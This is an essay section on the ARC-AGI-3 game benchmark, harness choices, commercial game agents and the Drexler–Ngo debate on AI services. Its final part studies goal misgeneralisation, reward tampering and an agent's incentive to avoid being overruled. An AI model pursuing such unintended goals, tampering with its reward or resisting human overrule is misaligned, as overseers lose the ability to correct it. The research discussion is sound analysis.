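Keeping the test material secret only partly solves this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the nonprofit's two earlier puzzle benchmarks lost much of their value even though the test puzzles stayed private. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with software and train on the reasoning. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a grid of digits. Those are the benchmark's usual colours for these digits, but the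 prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a studio that made 135 small games, each meant to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check for overlap, the team asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and share few mechanics with them. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of those 110, called the semi-private set.

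### What the player sees

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, with a 1 in 355 chance in the public game ls20.

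The public game s5i5 contains coloured mechanisms that can grow, shrink and turn, and the player has to find out which clicks do what. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes that OpenAI's model wrote as it played. Astra had found that one spot on the grid lengthened the mechanism with colour number 14, another shortened the one with colour 9, and a third rotated something. On level 8 it wrote this plan:

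extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

It would lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. Once a player understands the controls, the hard part is finding the right sequence.

The official prompt gives the model the goal of winning but doesn't specify the winning condition. The foundation calls working this out "goal-setting", which is a generous term because the agent doesn't choose a goal of its own. It only has to discover the single winning condition that each game's designer chose, though this takes more initiative than following one of SIMA's instructions.

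### How the score works

In a 2025 preview competition, the organisers ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The winner used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored until it hit on a solution. The final benchmark makes this kind of search expensive. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the level score is:

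S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number. (The formula printed in the paper would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text and *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on these games, both give a maximum of 115%.)

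Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented example with six levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0.0 |

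The last column adds up to 10.5 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 50% for this game. A cap prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. This agent completed levels with a combined weight of 15, so it could not have scored more than 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average across all games.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so on the hardest levels the AI may be compared with only the more successful players.

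The baseline at the launch in March 2026 was the second-best of the ten players, which was stricter than the current one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at that time. The foundation's revised paper in April gives the same model 0.50%, the best score at release.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

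Several models have since come close to the maximum:

- Gemini 4 Argon: 97.46% (13 October)
- Claude Fable 5.2: 97.72% (9 November)
- Gemini 4 Carbon: 99.09% (10 November)
- GPT-6.2: 100.00% (17 November)

This list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 fits the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores may also come from that kind of setup. The list therefore doesn't show that those scores are improvements on 62.7%.

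Many other new models still do badly. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, although it solved 89% of the puzzles in the original ARC-AGI-1.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

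### What the harness remembers

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how much of the game's history a harness shows the model, which tools it provides or whether the model can send several actions at once. These choices can greatly affect scores. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a custom harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built, but in another game it scored 0% with or without that harness.

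By the foundation's account, the researchers built their harnesses around three other games, so both of these games were new to them. The harness transferred to one and failed in the other. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that gains from custom harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, which overstates the result.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official test had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning models write private reasoning before they answer, and the official harness discarded it after every action. OpenAI's own harness kept this reasoning and turned on "compaction", which summarises old context instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol then scored 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official test. The two scores may not come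 from the same set of games, because the increase is nearly fivefold and OpenAI's title says "tripled".

François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, largely accepted the objection. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

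The foundation therefore tested Astra both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
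| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the first row. Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

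In the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with low reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because the two models used different harnesses, but its title goes too far. Unlike Mineflayer, the adapter supplies no information about the game. It helps the model keep track of its own work. The human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. The 99.9% fairly describes what Astra can do in these games with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different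 companies under the same conditions.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither score settles whether he is right. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world.

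### New games in a familiar format

The semi-private games may be new to a model but not very different from those it practised on. They all use the same grid, colours and small set of actions, and developers have been able to study the public games since the benchmark came out. A company could train a model on thousands of imitations without seeing a test game. The test would then be closer to XLand's, where the agent faced new tasks in a familiar simulator.

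Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this explains Opus 5's jump to 30%. The foundation credits better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Witness is a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of a puzzle built around common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

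The visual format also adds to the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark about discovering the rules of games, includes a side experiment with five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although it had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier and some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that text can't reproduce. Still, it suggests that some models that failed ARC-AGI-3 could work out rules of this kind and had more trouble with the grids.

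### The 100 most popular games

ARC-AGI-3's games are tiny compared with commercial video games. Julian Togelius and colleagues argue in a paper that AI still can't learn an unfamiliar video game the way people do. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper's prediction of "almost certain failure" for a language model playing a game it has not seen. Exame (2026) also covered the story on 15 April.

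NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning can fail after even a small change to a game. Planning systems like those for chess need a fast, accurate simulation, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learn mostly from text, not from sequences of game states and actions, and often need software made for a specific game to succeed at it, even if the game is well known. The paper says the same reasoning explains why programming is an exception, since it resembles a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and models have trained on it extensively.

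Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether an AI can play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without having trained on them, in about the time a person would need. That may be tens of hours per game for a skilled player. They write that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

In April, the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which supported the prediction of almost certain failure. By September, that prediction no longer held for unfamiliar games in general. The results also weaken another part of the argument, that language models cannot build up knowledge over a long interaction. Astra could do this by keeping and summarising earlier work, at least in short games (people who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of 8.1 minutes).

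The critique holds up much better for commercial games, which often run in real time and in three dimensions and may take a player many hours to learn. None of the longest runs by AI agents shows an agent learning an unfamiliar game of this kind. The new games Lumine played resembled the one it had trained on, and the Argon agents already knew Minecraft.

The proposed test would be hard to run fairly. A new model may already have learned a lot about the most popular games from guides, and many of these games lack a clear way to win. Popular Science cites Red Dead Redemption, whose missions have definite endings but whose overall aim is much vaguer. A fair version would probably need newly released games and an agreed finishing point for each, such as the end of the main story.

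## What game studios buy and why AI laboratories build general players

A game studio has little use for an agent that could learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam. It already knows which game its agent has to play, and it wants people to enjoy playing with or against that agent. AI laboratories build general players mostly for uses outside games.

### Opponents: GT Sophy

Since 2023, Sony has used a specialist agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), to drive rival cars in the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo 7. According to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023), GT Sophy learned to race from scratch with little human intervention and reached a superhuman level.

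The first public test of Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, was a special event with four AI-controlled opponents on a limited number of tracks (Engadget, *Sony's 'GT Sophy' racing AI is taking all Gran Turismo 7 challengers*). That version could drive four cars. By November 2023, according to Gran Turismo's website, version 2.0 could drive 340 cars, or 95% of the models in the game, on nine tracks. Sony then added the agent to the Custom Race mode, where players choose which cars it drives (Sony AI, 2025). Sony now also sells an add-on with 50 races, all against version 3.0 (Gran Turismo, *Real Racing Is Here!*, 2025).

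GT Sophy handles a lot of variety, but only within one game. Players set up the race and the agent drives, but they can't give it instructions such as "stay behind the red car".

Predictable behaviour matters because the add-on includes 24-hour races and allows no retries. An opponent that occasionally rammed other cars for no reason could ruin a long session. Sony promises realistic "tail-to-nose" racing, but its announcement has no figures on whether players prefer GT Sophy to simpler opponents.

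Superhuman skill is not much of a selling point either. Seong Jun-sik, who heads AI research for games at the South Korean publisher Krafton, told reporters that players dislike AI bots that are too good, and that Krafton would rather make a humanlike character that people want as a partner (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표*). AlphaZero's measure of success, winning as often as possible, would be the wrong one for such a character.

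### Teammates: PUBG Ally

Krafton's attempt at such a partner is PUBG Ally, which it developed with NVIDIA for the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds. The company ran a two-week public test from 17 June 2026, according to its press release in 蕃新聞's *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026). Each player teamed up with an AI character named Ella and could speak to it in English, Korean or Chinese.

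Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son, who worked on the project at Krafton, explained its design to NVIDIA (2026). A request such as "find me a suppressor", which is a gun attachment, would go through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text.
2. A language model with two billion parameters decides what it needs to know and asks the game engine for it. The engine answers in plain text, for example with a list of nearby items or the number of bullets in Ella's rifle.
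3. The model writes a reply, which a second model speaks aloud, and chooses an action.
4. A behaviour tree, a traditional set of rules for picking a character's next move, carries out the action. It also handles movement, aiming and combat reflexes without waiting for the language model.

Ella accepts goals in ordinary speech, but it can act on them only in ways that the behaviour tree supports. Krafton limited the test to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items, because a closed world made the rest of the work much easier. The small model then learned from a larger model's example responses, some of which showed when to look up a fact and what Ella couldn't do.

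The team had tried bigger cloud models, but these often answered too slowly for a firefight. The small model runs on the player's own computer, in the graphics memory PUBG leaves free, and a card with 8 gigabytes is enough. Kim and Son say that players in their tests valued quick responses and that in this setting being available at once matters more than general-purpose reasoning alone, but they give no scores for this.

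At least one reviewer was unimpressed with Ella. In PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends*, Ella marks an enemy more than 200 metres away, then says no one is in sight when told to attack. Later it reports that a supply crate has gone when the crate is still there. Kim and Son say that Ella's factual claims come from engine data it has just fetched, so these mistakes may come from looking up too little or acting on old results. The reviewer also complained that Ella refused to discuss anything except the game, though Krafton presumably intended this restriction.

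This was one person's session, so it can't show how often Ella fails. But it illustrates why a studio would want to limit what a teammate can do, since players notice contradictions.

In July Seong described Ally as still in development. Two of Krafton's other AI systems are even narrower. One predicts which team will win a tournament match, to give commentators something to talk about, and the other looks for cheats, with Krafton penalising up to 36,000 accounts a week. 蕃新聞 also mentions a plan to fine-tune Raon, Krafton's family of multimodal models, separately for each game, so players would meet a version of a general model adapted to the game they are playing.

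### Automated testers

Studios also need people to play unfinished games and look for faults. A general agent would be most useful to them for this testing. A tester's goals keep changing, from opening every door to finishing a level without buying anything. The game changes too, so a specialist agent might need retraining after each major update. A testing agent can also take longer to choose each action, and it doesn't have to share a player's graphics card with the game.

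There is little public evidence that studios use agents this way. PocketGamer.biz's *Google Cloud unveils autonomous AI agents as next phase of game development* (2026) reports on a presentation in which Google Cloud said agents could automate playtesting and help with development costs, which have risen by about 90% since 2017. Google Cloud sells the infrastructure for such agents, and its claim describes their potential rather than results measured by a studio.

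Gemini 4 Argon's Minecraft run cost about $5 to $10 per agent-hour. At that rate, 100 agents playing for ten hours would cost a studio roughly $5,000 to $10,000. One agent in the run also found a crafting quirk in Mineflayer, which is the kind of fault a tester looks for.

But the Argon agents read the game as text, and a missing texture or a character stuck halfway through a wall may be obvious only on the screen. Agents that play from the screen are much less reliable. When one gets stuck, the studio still needs a person to check whether the level is broken or the agent is lost.

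### What Google DeepMind wants from games

Google DeepMind justifies its general players by their value to AI research rather than by demand from studios. It announced *SIMA 2* as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, with implications for robotics, and described games as "a crucial proving ground for general intelligence". It listed navigation, tool use and working with others as skills that future assistants in the physical world will need. Although it called SIMA 2 an "interactive gaming companion", it also said the project is fundamentally a research endeavour. It released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview, and no SIMA product appears to have followed.

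This reasoning is older than SIMA. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in 2016 that games were a perfect platform for developing and testing AI quickly, but that he wanted to apply the methods to important real-world problems. In his Nobel lecture, he said that a problem suits AI if it has a huge space of possibilities, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Go meets all three criteria. The games SIMA plays fit them less well because their objectives are rarely so clear, but they are useful because they resemble the less orderly conditions in which a robot would have to work.

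Practice in a game is also safe, since a crash damages nothing and the developers can start again at once.

Sometimes the laboratory pays the studio. Google DeepMind bought a minority stake in the company behind EVE Online in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. Its research there uses an offline copy of the game, separate from the server where people play, so players don't get an AI companion from it.

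World models are closer to being products. In October 2026 Google and Unity, which makes software for building games, launched Playground, a service that creates games from written prompts. The Straits Times' *Google, Unity launch platform to create video games from prompts* (2026) describes it as building on Google's push into world models. In January, Google's prototype tool for generating worlds had alarmed investors and sent gaming shares sharply lower, but investors hardly reacted to Playground.

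These tools help people make games and don't need an agent that can play them. Google has avoided making big games since it closed its studios in 2021 and its streaming service, Stadia, in 2023.

### Have game-playing agents helped robots?

If SIMA 2's skills are building blocks for robots, some trace of them might appear in Google DeepMind's later robot models. On 30 July 2026, the company announced Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control an entire humanoid robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a watering can and carries it to a shelf, and others that tie knots or seal plastic bags.

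Parada doesn't mention SIMA, Genie or any training in video games. The transfer she describes is from one robot to another. A smaller model in the same family can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

Two other connections are weaker. Both projects use a reasoning model to break a job into steps for the action model to carry out, much as Gemini Pro did for SIMA 2, but many teams could arrive at that design independently. The projects also share contributors. Harris Chan, Kaustubh Sridhar and Junkyung Kim are credited on both, though the SIMA 2 team thanks Kim as a past or partial contributor. They may well have brought useful experience with them.

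An announcement can leave out training data, so gameplay may still have contributed. But the claim that SIMA 2 offers "a strong path toward application in robotics" is still a prediction, with no public result to support it. The robot models have also moved faster towards customers. Developers can use the reasoning model through Google AI Studio, and early-access partners can use the models that control movement.

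At Google, the clearest route from games to machines is through world models rather than game-playing agents. Smartmania reports that the self-driving company Waymo built its car simulator on Genie 3, and that Hassabis said Genie 3 had learned partly from artificial data produced by game engines. Games helped to create a place to practise without an agent having to master a game first.

Controlled tests elsewhere give mixed results. Choi and colleagues found that labelled gameplay videos helped with simulated navigation but not with a robot arm. This makes sense because steering through a room looks much the same in a game, while handling objects depends on fine movements and forces that a mouse doesn't capture.

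### General Intuition and the market for recorded play

General Intuition has made the biggest bet on this kind of transfer. Its sister company, Medal, lets players upload clips of their games, which come with the players' actions. Medal has more than 17 million monthly users and is on track for three billion clips a year. The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to buy the data.

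General Intuition has raised money three times in about a year:

- $134 million in October 2025, when its early focus was games and search-and-rescue drones, according to PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $134m to train AI agents using gameplay videos* (2025);
- $320 million in a round that closed in January 2026 and valued the company at $2.3 billion;
- $220 million in September 2026, at a valuation of $6.2 billion.

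General Intuition's aims have broadened as its valuation has risen. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) describes systems for robotics and autonomous driving, and quotes the company as having "no interest in building games". Pim de Witte, the company's chief executive, told GamesBeat in *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* (2026) that the models predict what people do in games, not what games look like.

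In PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026), de Witte's main argument is that people play games and operate robots remotely with the same input, vision, and the same output, controller movements. This describes driving a wheeled robot with a gamepad well. It fits less well with the robot hand in Parada's examples, which has 22 independent movements, while a gamepad's two sticks give four continuous values. Many clips are also highlights. When GamesBeat asked whether players upload only their victories, de Witte called this a shallow objection and said the company also has other kinds of data.

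Silicon Canals reports that a General Intuition model trained entirely on games controlled a four-legged robot after fine-tuning on only eight minutes of real robot data. The robot found its way around an office with a single front camera while people walked past. To show how much the games contributed, General Intuition would have to train the same network on those eight minutes alone and compare the results. Even a large difference would only show that navigation transfers, and navigation is the skill that transfers most easily in almost every experiment with game agents.

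Evidence of customers is weaker than evidence of investors. In June 2026 GamesBeat reported that the company had connected its first partners in games, simulation and robotics to its models, but didn't name them. The company opened a waitlist for others in September. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from its competitor Physical Intelligence, names a company that Physical Intelligence works with, Actor, which operates in Utah.

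De Witte sees a use for his models inside games. Ordinary bots read the game's internal data, so they know where a player is hiding, and developers then have to weaken them in other ways. A bot that saw only the screen would have the same limits as a person. This is probably the best commercial case for a general player as an opponent, but it would take a lot of computing power and memory. Krafton struggled to fit one small language model into the memory that PUBG leaves free, and a match may need dozens of opponents, each processing its own view. De Witte concedes that "AI hasn't really done anything for games yet".

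### Why general models reach games anyway

The different choices make sense as a matter of cost. Suppose a specialist costs S to build for each use, while a general model costs F to train once and c to adapt each time. For n uses, the general model is cheaper if

F + n·c < n·S, which means n > F / (S − c)

If a specialist cost $3 million, a general model $100 million and each adaptation of it $1 million (all invented figures), the general model would break even at 50 uses. Sony needs an opponent for one game, so a specialist would be cheaper. Krafton's press release lists 19 studios, so adapting a shared model could start to make sense there. General Intuition hopes to serve games, cars, drones and many kinds of robot, and building a specialist for each looks wasteful.

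The formula leaves out quality and speed, which can rule out a general model even if it is cheap. The cloud models, for example, were too slow for PUBG Ally. But the formula does explain cases like the Minecraft run. Games alone would never have covered the cost of Gemini 4 Argon, but Google had already paid that cost for other reasons. F therefore no longer mattered, and trying the model in one more game cost about a thousand dollars.

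AI developers use games both to showcase general models and to get things they can't easily get elsewhere. The Minecraft run fits the first use, as does Google's habit of showing off new Gemini models by having them program a game. The second use includes the offline copy of EVE Online, where Google DeepMind studies abilities its agents lack, and Medal's clips, which are General Intuition's raw material. Money does seem to follow general models, although the evidence is mainly what investors expect. General Intuition's valuation rose by a factor of 2.7 between its last two rounds, while its partners remained unnamed.

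Customers may still want specialised behaviour even though AI laboratories have reasons to train general models. Physical Intelligence's customers upload their own data and fine-tune the model for their application. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition expects thousands of different robots in the near future, each for a precisely defined task, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. One broadly trained model could be used in many of them, much as Krafton plans to use Raon in its separate games.

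## Whether general game agents count against building AI as bounded services

A company that fine-tunes a general robot model for one job is buying a service. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that most practical demand for AI is for services like this, so meeting it doesn't require a general agent that pursues goals of its own. Game agents test his argument because several accept almost any goal a user can put into words, and one team of agents worked on a single goal for more than a day.

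### Drexler's argument

Drexler makes his case across many short sections. Put together, it has four steps:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single task needs every ability an AI could have (Section 12).
2. Developers can get broad ability by combining narrower systems. Other systems match requests to them and build new ones to fill the gaps (Sections 38 and 39).
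3. A system can know a great deal, or learn through open-ended exploration, and still do only the task someone requests (Sections 7 and 21).
4. A task with limits on its scope and duration gives a system no reason to protect itself or gather resources for the long term (Section 19).

If all of this is right, a general agent with goals of its own would add danger and not much else.

Section 39 explains how the matching could work. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar vectors. A system could do the same for requests and services, and send each request q to the service k whose vector points in the most similar direction:

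similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for how much a job involves combat and one for how much it involves navigation. "Go to your ship, but watch out for wolves" might be (0.2, 0.9). A navigation service at (0, 1) would have a similarity of 0.98 to that job, and a combat service at (1, 0) only 0.22, so the navigation service would get the job. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. If no service is close enough, a slower and more expensive system trains a new one.

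Drexler's clearest example of broad knowledge in a bounded system is machine translation. Translating well requires knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives, but the system only takes in a text and returns a translation. Adding more knowledge of chemistry makes it better at translating chemistry books but doesn't give it any other task.

He also anticipated agents like XLand's. He accepts that human-like learning in rich environments may be essential to general intelligence, and that it brings its own risks. But he argues that even an unlimited range of bounded practice tasks doesn't naturally produce anything like a person's life goals.

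A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saying, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. AlphaZero could not do this, because its developers fixed how much it searched and its only possible actions were moves on a board.

Drexler expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that agents told to maximise money would be especially difficult to handle. The existence of a general game agent therefore doesn't refute him, but it would count against him if the agent did the same work better or more cheaply than a set of services.

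### The case for one general system

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and that it would be hard to combine weaker ones into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

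Many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example is his own critique, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. It isn't obvious how to split that work between a service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays. Ngo doesn't object to systems with parts, but he argues that developers who insist on specifying, or even understanding, what each part does will lose to developers who let training determine the structure.

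Ngo also expected a single system to be more efficient than many separate services. People use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if a thousand services all need vision, memory and planning, it makes sense to build those abilities once. A system that could learn a new task as quickly as a person does would be better still, because nobody would have to retrain it. Ngo thinks such a system would be the kind of general agent that worries safety researchers, rather than a service.

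Finally, something has to combine the services when a new task comes along. An overseer that did this would need a broad understanding of the world and very long episodes to carry out and monitor complicated plans. Competition would also push people out of the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive and might give the combined system an endless goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

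### Testing both views on the game agents

Drexler was too pessimistic about what one system could learn. In Section 17 he asked why anyone would expect an advantage from training one system on radically different tasks, when transfer was hard even between similar games. SIMA later outperformed specialists trained on single environments, though those specialists were weak. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that finished Minecraft, also writes software and plans a robot's movements. SIMA 2 lost some of its skill in science and mathematics while learning to play, so generality still has a drawback, but a far smaller one than Drexler's question implied.

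The design of *SIMA 2* fits Drexler's picture better. Separate models set the practice tasks, plan, press the keys and score the results. Each has a defined job, so the developers can rewrite the task setter's prompt or test the scorer by itself. He claims this as one of the main advantages of services.

However, these models are all versions of Gemini. In Section 20, Drexler argues that AI systems can check one another reliably if they differ in their training, knowledge and roles. SIMA 2's models have different roles but share much of their training and knowledge, so a scorer may miss the same things as the agent it scores. The Observer in the Minecraft run had the same weakness because it used the same model as the players.

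That run also supports Ngo's doubts about having people divide the work. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody assigned roles to the four agents, who settled into them on their own. Their arrangement was good enough to win and required no design work from the researchers. The researchers didn't compare it with a team that had assigned roles, so it's unclear whether it was any better.

AdA partly conflicts with Ngo's view. He expected that agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds would not be bounded, even if people used them as services, and he thought fast learning of new tasks didn't fit Drexler's model. AdA was trained this way and learns a new game's rules within minutes, but when the episode ends it loses its goal and everything it learned during the episode. AdA is far weaker than the systems Ngo had in mind, so we can't infer from it what those would be like, but it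 shows that an agent can learn quickly without keeping a goal for long.

His prediction about overseers has held up better. SIMA 2 needed a planner to follow longer plans, and the Argon agents kept to one goal for almost 10,000 times the length of a ten-second SIMA instruction.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Both services and general agents may pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) examines cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct.

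In the main example, an agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can see its past rewards. During training, a partner that knows the order is sometimes present. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

The researchers then swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed this partner from penalty to penalty, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. Nobody had ever rewarded it for following. (Its training did include predicting where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.)

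A loss of ability looks quite different. When its view was turned upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. An agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, so keeping its ability made the agent's result worse.

The rewards couldn't prevent this because two different behaviours earned almost the same in training. If f₁ is visiting the spheres in the right order, f₂ is following the partner, and s is the score, then

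s(f₁, training) ≈ s(f₂, training), but s(f₂, test) < s(f₁, test)

The network may learn either one, depending on chance and on the kind of solution its design favours. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is also capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning roughly that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task.

Bounded services can fail in this way too. Drexler points out that nobody has to define translation formally, because the training data and the scoring make the task clear, but data can fit two tasks at once. In another of the 2022 experiments, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it asked the user for the two unknown values in a sum and then answered. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was. Limiting the task kept the mistake small but didn't make the model learn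 the right task.

Running an agent for longer can be enough to expose a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues built a simple grid game where an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields. When a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present and shields are valuable. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and missed apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had seen the game without monsters and played almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

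A developer who trains an agent on short instructions and then runs it for a day makes the same kind of change. More varied training helps, as it did in the grid game, but the developer has to guess which kinds of variety will matter.

Better planning may not correct a wrongly learned goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring is biased, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong outcome more efficiently. Replacing SIMA 2's planner with a stronger model could therefore make a wrongly learned goal more harmful.

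Later papers extend the idea of goal misgeneralisation but still draw on the examples from 2022. In one, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from misspecification, where the reward is wrong, and notes that both can happen at once. The paper also treats reward tampering, a system interfering with its own reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

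*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers what happens when people try to overrule an agent. Any incentive the agent has to avoid being overruled depends on the goal it learned, so a harmless-sounding intended goal offers little reassurance.

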